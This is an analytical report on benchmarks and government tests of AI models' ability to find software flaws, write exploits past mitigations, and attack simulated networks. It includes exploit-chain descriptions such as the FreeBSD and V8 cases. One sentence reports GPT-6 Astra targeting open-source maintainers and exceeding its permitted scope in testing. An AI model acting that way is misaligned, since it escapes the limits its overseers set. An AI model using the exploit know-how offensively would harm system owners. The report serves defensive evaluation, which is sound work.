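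Cloudflare now assigns the keys in a fixed rotation, so that no two sandboxes within 32 gigabytes of each other share one. An attacker who corrupts the position of an item in a list can reach no further than that, so the keys should block every attempt of that kind. Sandboxes further apart do share keys, and protection between them depends on the V8 sandbox preventing the attacker from forming a suitable address. Corry and Gupta also assume that the attacker can't run native code, which could switch the keys off. A zero-day in V8 might let the attacker run it.

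Cloudflare also changed the detector to handle long-lived programs and heavy network traffic. Schwarzl and Pedersen are investigating whether it could recognise the pattern of messages to a remote clock. Blocking such clocks completely would require cutting customers' programs off from outside servers.

Another proposal, LeakLess, would keep passwords and tokens in a separate process or on a separate machine and add them to outgoing requests only when needed. This defence is suited to attacks that can steal only small amounts of data, because the few items worth stealing would be elsewhere. But developers would have to mark every secret by hand, some programs need to work with their secrets directly, and Schwarzl and colleagues don't know whether the method would work at Cloudflare's scale.

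Cloudflare does not claim to have eliminated Spectre. V8's developers have not yet converted every kind of object to the sandbox, and other variants of the attack may still work. Cloudflare had memory protection keys in place about eleven months before it published the attack. It also found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness in the previous three years. That finding is only moderately reassuring, because the detector had missed the researchers' own attack and Cloudflare has not explained what other records it searched.

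## Tests of AI models at finding flaws and writing exploits

AI models have recently become much better at writing exploits for ordinary software flaws, which takes the same kind of patient engineering as the second attack on Cloudflare.

In early 2024, according to Lbath and colleagues, language models mostly carried out single steps that people had planned, such as drafting a fix for a warning from another tool. The first agents, in which a model plans the whole task, runs commands and reacts to the results, appeared the same year and found a few zero-days. In 2025, systems of this kind competed to find and patch flaws in open-source projects in the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The organisers had planted flaws in those projects, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the systems find flaws that programmers introduce by accident.

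Models became good at finding flaws before they became good at exploiting them. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas et al., March 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. The model could rarely turn such a flaw into an exploit.

### Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview

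Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs programs from web pages. The model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues repeated the test in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which produced working exploits 181 times. In 29 more attempts, it gained control of the processor's registers, which hold the values in use, but did not finish the exploit.

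These exploits attacked the engine on its own, without the process sandbox that surrounds it in the browser. A real attacker would need another exploit to escape that sandbox. The model also started from flaws that someone had already found. Because 181 is the number of successful attempts, many of the exploits may use the same flaw. Still, the earlier model almost always failed at the same task.

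In another Anthropic test, models had to find flaws themselves in about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs random input and watches for crashes. Each model got one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and Anthropic graded the worst crash it caused on a five-tier scale. Opus 4.6 and the related model Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 crashes in the two lowest tiers and one in the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the two lowest tiers and a handful in the next two. It reached the top tier, complete control over which instructions the program runs next, on ten fully patched targets.

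Ten in 7,000 is a low rate, but OSS-Fuzz had already been testing these projects for crashes, and an attacker interested in one of them could run the model many times. The test grades crashes rather than finished exploits, so it provides little evidence of how well mitigations would have worked.

Carlini and colleagues also gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and tried to write exploits to give an ordinary user full control of the machine, using additional flaws where one was not enough. More than half of these attempts succeeded. Carlini and colleagues state that the exploits they describe worked on fully hardened systems, but the two kernel exploits they explain in detail need a permission that most hardened machines withhold from ordinary users.

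### Heelan's stricter and stricter mitigations

Anthropic ran all these tests on its own models. An independent researcher, Sean Heelan, had already reported strong results from two older models, Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026). His target was a zero-day in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. His own Opus 4.5 agent had found the flaw, so neither model could have memorised an exploit for it.

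Heelan set up six scenarios with different mitigations and goals, such as opening a command shell or writing a file. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four, and together they wrote more than 40 different exploits. Most scenarios took less than an hour. Heelan gave each agent ten runs and capped each run at 30 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). That many tokens cost about $30 with Opus 4.5.

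In the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 had to write a chosen text to a chosen file despite these protections:

- ASLR hid the program's position in memory, and the processor refused to run data as code.
- Control-flow integrity restricted the places the program could jump to.
- A shadow stack, a protected second copy of the addresses that functions return to, blocked the usual way of stringing together pieces of existing code.
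- A sandbox stopped the program from starting a command shell.
- Heelan had removed QuickJS's own functions for using files and the operating system.

GPT-5.2 solved it with a chain of seven function calls that ran as the program exited. The successful run took just over three hours and cost about $50, or about $150 with the three other runs Heelan ran at the same time.

The model used known gaps in these protections, as human exploit writers usually do, and did not discover a general way to break any of them. Each protection blocked the obvious next step, so the model had to search for a route that none of them covered. That search is tedious for a person but was easy for the model, so layered protections with known gaps may work more as a delay and less as a barrier than their designers intended.

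Heelan warned that QuickJS has at most a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and is at least ten times simpler. He thought that models would probably manage the larger engines too, but that nobody could be sure without trying.

Heelan also explained why exploit writing suits AI models so well. An agent can work without human help if it has somewhere to experiment and a quick, reliable test of success. It can do the whole search for an exploit on a private copy of the software, and test each attempt by checking whether it does the forbidden thing. Heelan therefore expects an attacker's output to depend more on how many tokens they can afford than on how many hackers they employ. He was less sure about agents moving through a live network, where one wrong action can alert the defenders and end the attack.

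### ExploitGym with mitigations off and on

A much larger test, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), followed in May. It used 898 real flaws that the software's makers had already fixed, of which 520 came from ordinary programs such as FFmpeg, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the agent received the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it, but not the patch. The agent had two hours to run unauthorised code on a separate target machine and prove it had done so by fetching a secret value.

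University researchers designed the benchmark, with advice from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They switched off the mitigations for the main test, then repeated every successful task with the mitigations on. The mitigations for ordinary programs were ASLR and stack canaries, which are secret values placed in memory so that the program can detect an overwritten return address. V8 had ASLR and the V8 sandbox, the same protection that stopped the second Spectre attack on Cloudflare. The kernel had KASLR and a restriction on features that expose more of the kernel to ordinary users.

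Each cell gives the number of working exploits with mitigations off, then on.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 0 |
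| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 7 → 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 0 |

Mitigations blocked all the exploits of the four weakest models, 94% of GPT-5.4's, 83% of GPT-5.5's and 71% of Mythos Preview's. Old, widely used defences still stop most of these attacks, but a smaller share as the models improve. Heelan's caution about larger targets also looks justified, because GPT-5.4, which is newer than the model that bypassed every mitigation on QuickJS, wrote 15 exploits for V8 without mitigations and none with them.

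One of those 15 began with a five-line example that crashed only the debugging version of V8 and caused a harmless error in the normal version. GPT-5.4 identified what triggered the fault and found a variant that read memory past the end of an object. It extended this to reading any address in the process, then redirected the program to run a command. When Wang and colleagues switched the defences back on, ASLR kept the agent from working out the addresses reliably, and the sandboxes blocked the last steps.

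The figures in the table probably overstate the effect of the mitigations. Each rests on a single attempt per task, so some exploits would have failed on a second attempt even with nothing changed. But the agents could reset the target whenever they liked, which helped some exploits get past ASLR by guessing the last few bits of an address over several tries. A live server might limit the number of tries or alert somebody when it kept crashing. In some kernel cases the agents got past KASLR using side-channel leaks, as TONTOU had, so side channels may help an AI attacker most as one step in a longer chain.

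The two-hour limit lowered the score of the best model, Mythos Preview. When given six hours, it was still adding exploits well after the second hour, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws, but the other 741 are not necessarily safe, since more time could yield more exploits. Some of them may also be impossible to exploit, so they can't all be counted as failures.

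The agents often broke in through a flaw other than the one they had been studying. With these cases included, Mythos Preview fetched the secret value in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210. Usually the agent had found a more useful flaw nearby. Occasionally it abandoned the original flaw as unusable and searched the program for others. The programs were old versions, so a model may sometimes have recalled a published flaw rather than discovering one.

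Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exploited 91 of the same flaws. If each model's successes had been spread randomly across the flaws, the overlap would have been about 21, so flaws that one model can exploit tend to be exploitable by the other. A defender could use one model to decide which patches are urgent, but using Mythos Preview alone would have missed about a quarter of the flaws that GPT-5.5 exploited.

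Comparisons between the two models need some care because Anthropic ran Mythos Preview itself and gave it extra instructions. The judging also differed. Wang and colleagues normally used two AI judges, one from each company, to decide whether an exploit had used the intended flaw, but only Claude judged Anthropic's runs. In a check against human experts on 58 cases, Claude was wrong twice, both times by accepting an exploit that had used a different flaw. This error is too small to explain the difference in totals, but it could have slightly raised Mythos Preview's score.

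### ExploitBench and the V8 sandbox

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested how far models could get in exploiting 41 known flaws in V8 with all its default defences on from the start. The agent received a description of each flaw and its patch, but no input that triggered the flaw. It could take up to 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one command. Each model attempted each flaw three times, and Lee and Brumley counted the best result.

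The evaluation checked each run for 16 separate abilities, such as reading memory inside the V8 sandbox or writing memory outside it, instead of marking the whole run as a success or failure. An automatic test verified each ability with random values that changed every time, so a model could not pass by claiming success or copying an address. Anthropic ran the Claude models, and Lee and Brumley verified the results.

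The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, with which each model reached each stage.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside the sandbox | Gained some access outside it | Ran its own code | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
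| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |

The V8 sandbox stopped the eight publicly available models almost completely. GPT-5.5 got past it on two flaws and ran its own code on one only when it used OpenAI's own agent software. Mythos Preview gained some control inside the sandbox on 35 flaws, got out on 21 and ran its own code on 18. The sandbox was the same in every run, so the difference came from the attacker. Cloudflare's new protections are designed for attackers who cannot run native code, but Mythos Preview could do so with 18 known flaws, all now patched. Services like Cloudflare's therefore still need to install V8 patches quickly.

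Running code inside V8 is roughly like taking over one browser tab. The browser's process sandbox would still separate the attacker from the rest of the computer. Cheng and colleagues give a slightly higher count for Mythos Preview, 21 flaws of 41, because they add results from a second version of the test, in which the software reminded the model to keep working or finish in time.

Google pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws. At $204 a run, three runs on each of the 41 flaws cost about $25,000, or about $1,400 for each flaw that Mythos Preview exploited. That figure excludes the labour of setting up the tests, but it suggests that the cost of producing an exploit for a known browser flaw has fallen well below Google's reward.

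One of Mythos Preview's exploits also worked almost every time, whereas the public exploits for the same flaw worked only some of the time. Lee had once discussed the plan it used with the author of a public exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complicated. A cap on attempts would barely slow an exploit this reliable.

With V8's mitigations on, Mythos Preview wrote exploits for 17 of 185 flaws in ExploitGym and 18 of 41 in ExploitBench. Neither figure is a general success rate for V8 flaws. ExploitBench allowed three attempts and showed the model the patch, while ExploitGym included many crashes found by automated tools, which Wang and colleagues consider harder to exploit than flaws that people report.

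All these flaws were public, so a model might have seen some of the exploits during training. Anthropic's SCONE-bench reduces this problem by using 12 flaws that became public after every tested model's training data ended. The targets are smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain, and the model has to find and exploit each flaw in a simulation. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit every contract within eight tries, taking $35 million in simulated money, $15 million more than the next best model. Memorised exploits cannot explain this result, but 12 contracts is a small sample, and the totals depend heavily on the contracts holding the most money.

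### Whether smaller models can do the same

The security company AISLE disputed how much of this ability was special to Mythos Preview. It used smaller models to reproduce some of the findings that Anthropic had published. This is good evidence that models below the frontier can recognise subtle flaws. But anyone who reproduces a published finding already knows which program has the flaw and what the right answer looks like, while someone searching an unfamiliar project has to work without that knowledge and sort real flaws from false alarms.

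Automatic checking makes the second problem easier for memory flaws. A tool called AddressSanitizer stops a program when it uses memory it shouldn't, which proves that the flaw is real. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and all were genuine. A cheap model that succeeds less often could make up for it by running more often, at least for flaws that a tool can confirm. Lbath and colleagues found that by August 2025, eight months before Mythos Preview, agents had searched real software without human help, and their reports were as accurate as an expert's. This evidence gives AISLE a strong case on finding flaws.

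The case is weaker for writing exploits, which reproducing findings doesn't test. In ExploitBench, even the small Haiku 4.5 triggered 5 of the 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 triggered 27, but no public model completed an exploit under the main conditions. The research organisation Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, and placed Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend, a lead that could disappear quickly.

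### The spread to open-weight models

In May 2026 the best open-weight models were far behind. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, exploited 4 of ExploitGym's 898 flaws with mitigations off and none with them on. Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available in 6 to 12 months.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, four months after Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic then compared the two models on flaws in browser engines. According to Lbath and colleagues, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. If Mythos Preview had about as many attempts, the difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic had a commercial reason to find its own model better, which makes such a close result more convincing.

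These rates should not be compared with the ExploitBench results from May. In those tests, Mythos Preview ran its own code in at least 28 of 123 runs (23%), so the later comparison probably used harder conditions. Browser engines are also only one kind of target.

The gap from the newest American models appears larger in Z.ai's own figures. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, Anthropic's successor to Mythos Preview. These scores probably include credit for partial progress rather than counting only flaws fully exploited. On CyberGym, which only asks a model to reproduce a known flaw by causing a crash, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. These results fit the earlier pattern, in which many models can trigger a flaw but far fewer can exploit it. KrASIA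 reports that Z.ai itself said GLM-5.3 was weaker at deeper exploitation.

GLM-5.3 also improved quickly on its predecessor, GLM-5.2, which had scored 24.4% on ExploitBench. Z.ai more than doubled that score without changing the base model, the version produced by the first and longest stage of training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model on security tasks in controlled environments, while KrASIA reports that the skill emerged from broader training. In either case, a company that releases a model's weights cannot rely on a release-day test to predict what the model will eventually be able to do, because anyone with enough computing power can train it further.

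Government testers have measured similar delays. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged GLM-5.2, released in June, about as capable in security work as Opus 4.6, released in February. According to Lbath and colleagues, CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the US frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured for models released between January and September 2025. Across twelve security benchmarks, Lbath and colleagues estimated a delay of about eight months, with a range of roughly five to ten. Benchmarks weigh skills differently, and a company may train its model on tasks that resemble them, so four to eight months seems a reasonable but imprecise estimate of the delay.

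### Limits that a provider places on its own model

A company that runs its model on its own servers can choose its customers, block requests, cap use and close accounts. Some evidence suggests that such limits work. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's normal safety filters back on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits. The filters stopped 88% of attempts before the agent had run any commands, and the rest got no further than initial exploration. But the agents used ordinary prompts and made no effort to disguise the task, so the result doesn't show whether the filters would stop a determined user.

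Published capability scores do not reflect these limits. CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards when it compared them on ExploitBench with Kimi K3, another Chinese model. An attacker who cannot get around the safeguards may find a somewhat weaker open-weight model more useful than the best closed one.

None of the provider's limits apply to a model that someone has downloaded. The provider has no account to close, no request logs to review and no way to take back the weights, and the user can remove any tendency to refuse by further training. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners and held back the weights for two weeks of safety work. It then released them under a licence that allows almost any use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

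Limits on a closed model therefore give defenders extra time, probably four to eight months at the current pace. The benefit depends on how they use it. Four months is nearly three times as long as a full fix typically took in Verizon's data, but organisations had not fully fixed most of the flaws there. A head start also helps only with the flaws that the early users look for, so owners of obscure or abandoned software gain little.

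An attacker with a downloaded model still has to pay for computing. Heelan's hardest exploit used 50 million tokens, and a search through a large project may use far more. This cost limits attacks much as a rate limit does, but the attacker sets the budget and the defender cannot lower it.

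## Tests of AI models on simulated networks

An exploit for one program rarely gets an attacker all the way from the edge of a company network to the data inside. To test whether AI models can carry out the remaining steps, researchers use cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to plan an attack, use what it finds on one machine to reach the next, and recover when a step fails.

*On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, January 2025) tested several language models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. None completed an attack from the command line, often because the commands they wrote were wrong. The team then built Incalmo, a layer of software between the model and the network. The model only had to choose a task, such as scanning a network or infecting a machine, and Incalmo issued the right commands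 and kept track of what the attack had found so far. With this help, models succeeded at least partly in nine of the ten networks. They could choose sensible next steps but could not reliably carry them out on their own. Within about a year, models could also carry out the steps reliably.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The UK's AI Security Institute built The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The agent has to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal credentials, move to other machines, and reverse-engineer software (work out what a program does without its source code). It writes its own commands and can use Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes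 with common hacking tools.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the whole attack. The agent starts with access to the network, and the designers deliberately left a route to the goal.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes a second range, Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The table gives AISI's results for both ranges, including those it published in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

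| Model | Reported in 2026 | The Last Ones, complete attacks | The Last Ones, average steps | Cooling Tower, complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | None | 16 of 32 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | – | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | – | 3 of 10 |

With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could be due to chance. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* had earlier reported only two successes for GPT-5.5. But the newer version of Mythos Preview probably is an improvement, because it was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower. The first version got stuck in the ordinary office part of that range, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

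A small improvement in reliability can make a large difference over 32 steps. If every step had the same chance of success and one failure ended the attack, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of steps to finish three attacks in ten, and at 98.4% to finish six. In practice an agent can retry a failed step, so it can finish with a much lower success rate per try, as long as it can make enough tries.

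### What a larger budget buys

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview kept completing more steps up to that limit, and AISI expected further gains beyond it. At the price Heelan paid for Opus 4.5 in his exploit tests, 100 million tokens would cost about $100, so most attackers could afford more.

A larger token budget lets an agent test more ideas and retry failed steps. Over a long attack, the record of its actions becomes too long for the model to read at once, so the software compresses the earlier part. AISI found that newer models gain the most from a large budget.

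Sustaining a long attack seems to be a separate skill from solving single tasks. AISI also has a set of shorter, self-contained tasks, and the newer version of Mythos Preview solved the six longest in every attempt. Each would take a human expert more than eight hours, and the model had only 2.5 million tokens per task. On The Last Ones it had up to 40 times as many tokens and still failed in four of ten attempts. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 shows a similar gap. AISI found that it matched Opus 4.6 on the shorter tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges, which put it about four months behind on single tasks and seven months behind on whole attacks.

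An attacker can also spend money on repeated attempts. A model that completes an attack in three out of ten attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, provided that a failed attempt doesn't alert the target.

### Alarms without consequences

The Last Ones, a simulated network, has no active defenders, and an agent faces no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. In a real company, repeated wrong passwords may lock an account, and a machine that starts scanning other machines may lose its network connection.

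In a hypothetical 32-step attack, each action has an independent 2% chance of provoking a response that ends the attack. An agent that gets every step right first time would finish 52% of its attacks. One that needs three tries per step would finish only 14%, because it takes 96 actions. At a 5% risk per action, even an agent that made no mistakes would finish only 19%. Retrying, which helps a model in an undefended range, could therefore greatly reduce its chances of success in a defended one, unless it finishes before anyone reacts.

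In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests the security skills of AI models, compares the OpenAI model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on separate small tasks. Average success rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% on evading detection. These figures cannot be converted into a chance of escaping a real security team, because such a team may watch for different signs and get several opportunities to notice an intruder. But they suggest that models have improved much less at staying hidden than at breaking in.

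### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Zero Energy, unlike AISI's earlier ranges, had no weak path built in for the models to find.

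Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many of its defences:

- The company's office, management and research systems had separate account directories, so an administrator of one did not automatically control the others.
- Administrators did their most sensitive work on a dedicated machine.
- The network signed or encrypted its internal traffic, which makes it harder to forge or read.
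- Endpoint protection, software that watches for malicious behaviour, ran on the machines.

The agents began on a Kali Linux machine with no login credentials for the company's systems. They had to obtain the password hash of the main administrator account in the research network. AISI told them the goal but not how to reach it.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both models reached the goal in every run that finished, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI thought that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have helped.

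A typical successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra. With GPT-6.2 Astra, it took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI spent five months building the range, not solving it, so the contrast some coverage drew between those five months and the five-hour run doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

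Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that the model is reliable on this network, since a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have a 5% chance of such a run. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all twelve attempts were on the same one.

AISI was most surprised by how the models worked. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It also said the results supported OpenAI's decision to place both models at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, one of the two ways a model can reach that level is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

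### How hard the hardened range was

Several features made Zero Energy easier than AISI had intended. The most serious was a misconfigured router on the range, which let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected services and domain controllers without first taking over a machine on the outside. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI describing this as a position of assumed compromise. The test therefore shows what the models can do after an initial break-in, but not whether they could have broken in. The result still matters because attackers often get a similar start by phishing an employee. AISI plans to test outside and inside starting positions separately.

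AISI also had to switch off Credential Guard because it did not work well on the range's nested virtual machines. This Windows feature keeps users' login secrets where even a compromised operating system should not be able to read them. It does not protect the account database on a domain controller, where the final hash would normally be, but it might have blocked some of the earlier thefts.

The models succeeded with endpoint protection running, so automatic blocking was not enough to stop them. Every run had this protection, so there is no comparison to show how much it slowed them down. Nobody read its alerts, because the range had no security team and no human or AI response to incidents. A responder who isolated a machine in the third hour might have ended even the fastest run.

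The result may be compatible with Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. A network that follows good practice almost everywhere can still contain one path an attacker can use, which a single well-protected program may not.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a reasonable claim about the models' skill, since better agent software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. But the findings don't establish a minimum success rate against real companies, because a security team that responds to alerts could lower that rate considerably.

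### From a range to a company

Real networks differ from Zero Energy in ways that can make them easier or harder to attack. They are usually larger, which gives an attacker more ways in but also more to search. Most rely on cloud services for logins and security, and Zero Energy had none. It also lacked the forgotten machines and outdated software that build up in a real company, and it had no employees to deceive. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

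A real company also depends on outside suppliers, and it can install a compromised update from one even if it has secured every machine it owns. Simulated networks with fixed boundaries usually leave these suppliers out. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding reports that the model targeted open-source maintainers and went outside its permitted scope during independent tests.

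Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could autonomously compromise some UK company networks, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, since a company whose alerts go unread overnight is in much the same position as the range. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run started at 6 pm on a Friday would end before 9:30 am on Saturday.

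This may not happen at once, partly because the models normally have safeguards, which were disabled in AISI's tests. Haigh expects open-weight models to reach a comparable level during 2027. AISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest that open-weight models may take longer to catch up on whole attacks than on single tasks.

Most steps in an ordinary intrusion probably do not need a zero-day. The Last Ones had a planted route, and much of the work was exploring, stealing credentials and moving between machines. Real incidents look similar. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of the incidents the NCSC recorded at large organisations began with attackers exploiting a public-facing application, phishing, misusing a valid account or exploiting a remote service. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC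 found that the weaknesses were not new even in recent AI-assisted attacks.

New flaws and techniques matter more once a network has closed the easy routes, as Zero Energy had tried to do. It is unclear how many of the models' discoveries there were zero-days. The systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards, so fixes may already have existed for some of the flaws. A new technique can also exploit a weak setting or an unexpected combination of features, which no patch would change. Whether a flaw is a zero-day hardly matters to a company that takes weeks to install patches, because a model can use publicly known flaws instead. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours, but the median time to patch in Verizon's data was 43 days.

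## AI-found flaws in deployed software and the public vulnerability records

Searches of released software give clearer evidence than simulated networks of whether a model discovered anything new, because a program's maintainers can say whether they already knew about a flaw. AI systems have now reported thousands of previously unknown flaws in released software, and the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. It is harder to tell how much of that increase came from AI and whether attackers have benefited as much as defenders.

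### From Big Sleep to Project Glasswing

Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for vulnerabilities, reported its first zero-days in real software in 2024. Lbath and colleagues count 87 reports on its public tracker by the end of October 2026, of which developers had fixed 82, or 94%. Developers fixed almost the same share (93%) of the 376 reports that Project Zero, Google's team of human specialists, made from 2019 to 2021. An AI can therefore match a very good human team when it sends developers a small number of carefully chosen reports, as Big Sleep did with fewer than four a month.

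Anthropic's Project Glasswing works on a much larger scale. In April 2026 the company gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could fix flaws before attackers got similar models. In its launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

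Anthropic also ran its own search of open-source software, using a simple method that Carlini and colleagues describe. The model is given a copy of the program, on a computer with no internet connection, and a one-paragraph instruction to find a vulnerability. It first scores every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of the model then start from different files, highest scores first, so that they are less likely to find the same flaw hundreds of times. Finally, another copy reads each report and discards flaws that are real but trivial.

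### Two old flaws in network code

The oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues describe had been in OpenBSD's code for handling TCP connections for 27 years. When some data is lost in transit, the receiving computer can tell the sender which ranges arrived, so the sender resends only the rest. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps and updates it after each of these messages.

The code checked that the end of each reported range was plausible, but not the start, which is usually harmless. Another part of the code could delete the only gap in the list and then try to attach a new gap to the deleted one. This required the start of the range to be both below one number and above a higher one. That is impossible with ordinary numbers, but TCP's numbers return to zero after reaching their maximum, like the hours on a clock. A false start far enough from the real data therefore made both comparisons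 come out true, and the computer wrote to an invalid address and crashed.

Each step looks harmless on its own, which may be why people missed the flaw for so long. An attacker could use it to repeatedly crash any OpenBSD machine that accepted TCP connections, but not to take control of the machine. The model found no more serious flaw in OpenBSD.

A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system, was much worse because it let anyone who could reach the server take full control without a password. The network file-sharing code copied data from a request into a space that was too small, so an attacker could overwrite the memory next to it. Mythos Preview found the flaw after searching hundreds of files for several hours, and wrote a working exploit without human help.

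The usual mitigations did not apply. Stack canaries detect this kind of overwriting, but FreeBSD's compiler setting added them only to functions that stored text in a certain way, and this function stored its data as whole numbers. FreeBSD also did not randomise its kernel's position in memory. Carlini and colleagues admit that they might have dismissed the flaw as unexploitable if they had done no more than read the code.

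The last obstacle was that the server rejected any request without a number derived from its identity and start time. Trying every possible number could have taken about 4.3 billion requests, which a rate limit might have made impractical. But the model found that many of these servers reveal their identity and approximate start time to anyone who asks, so it needed only a few guesses. A rate limit set to prevent the full search would not have stopped them.

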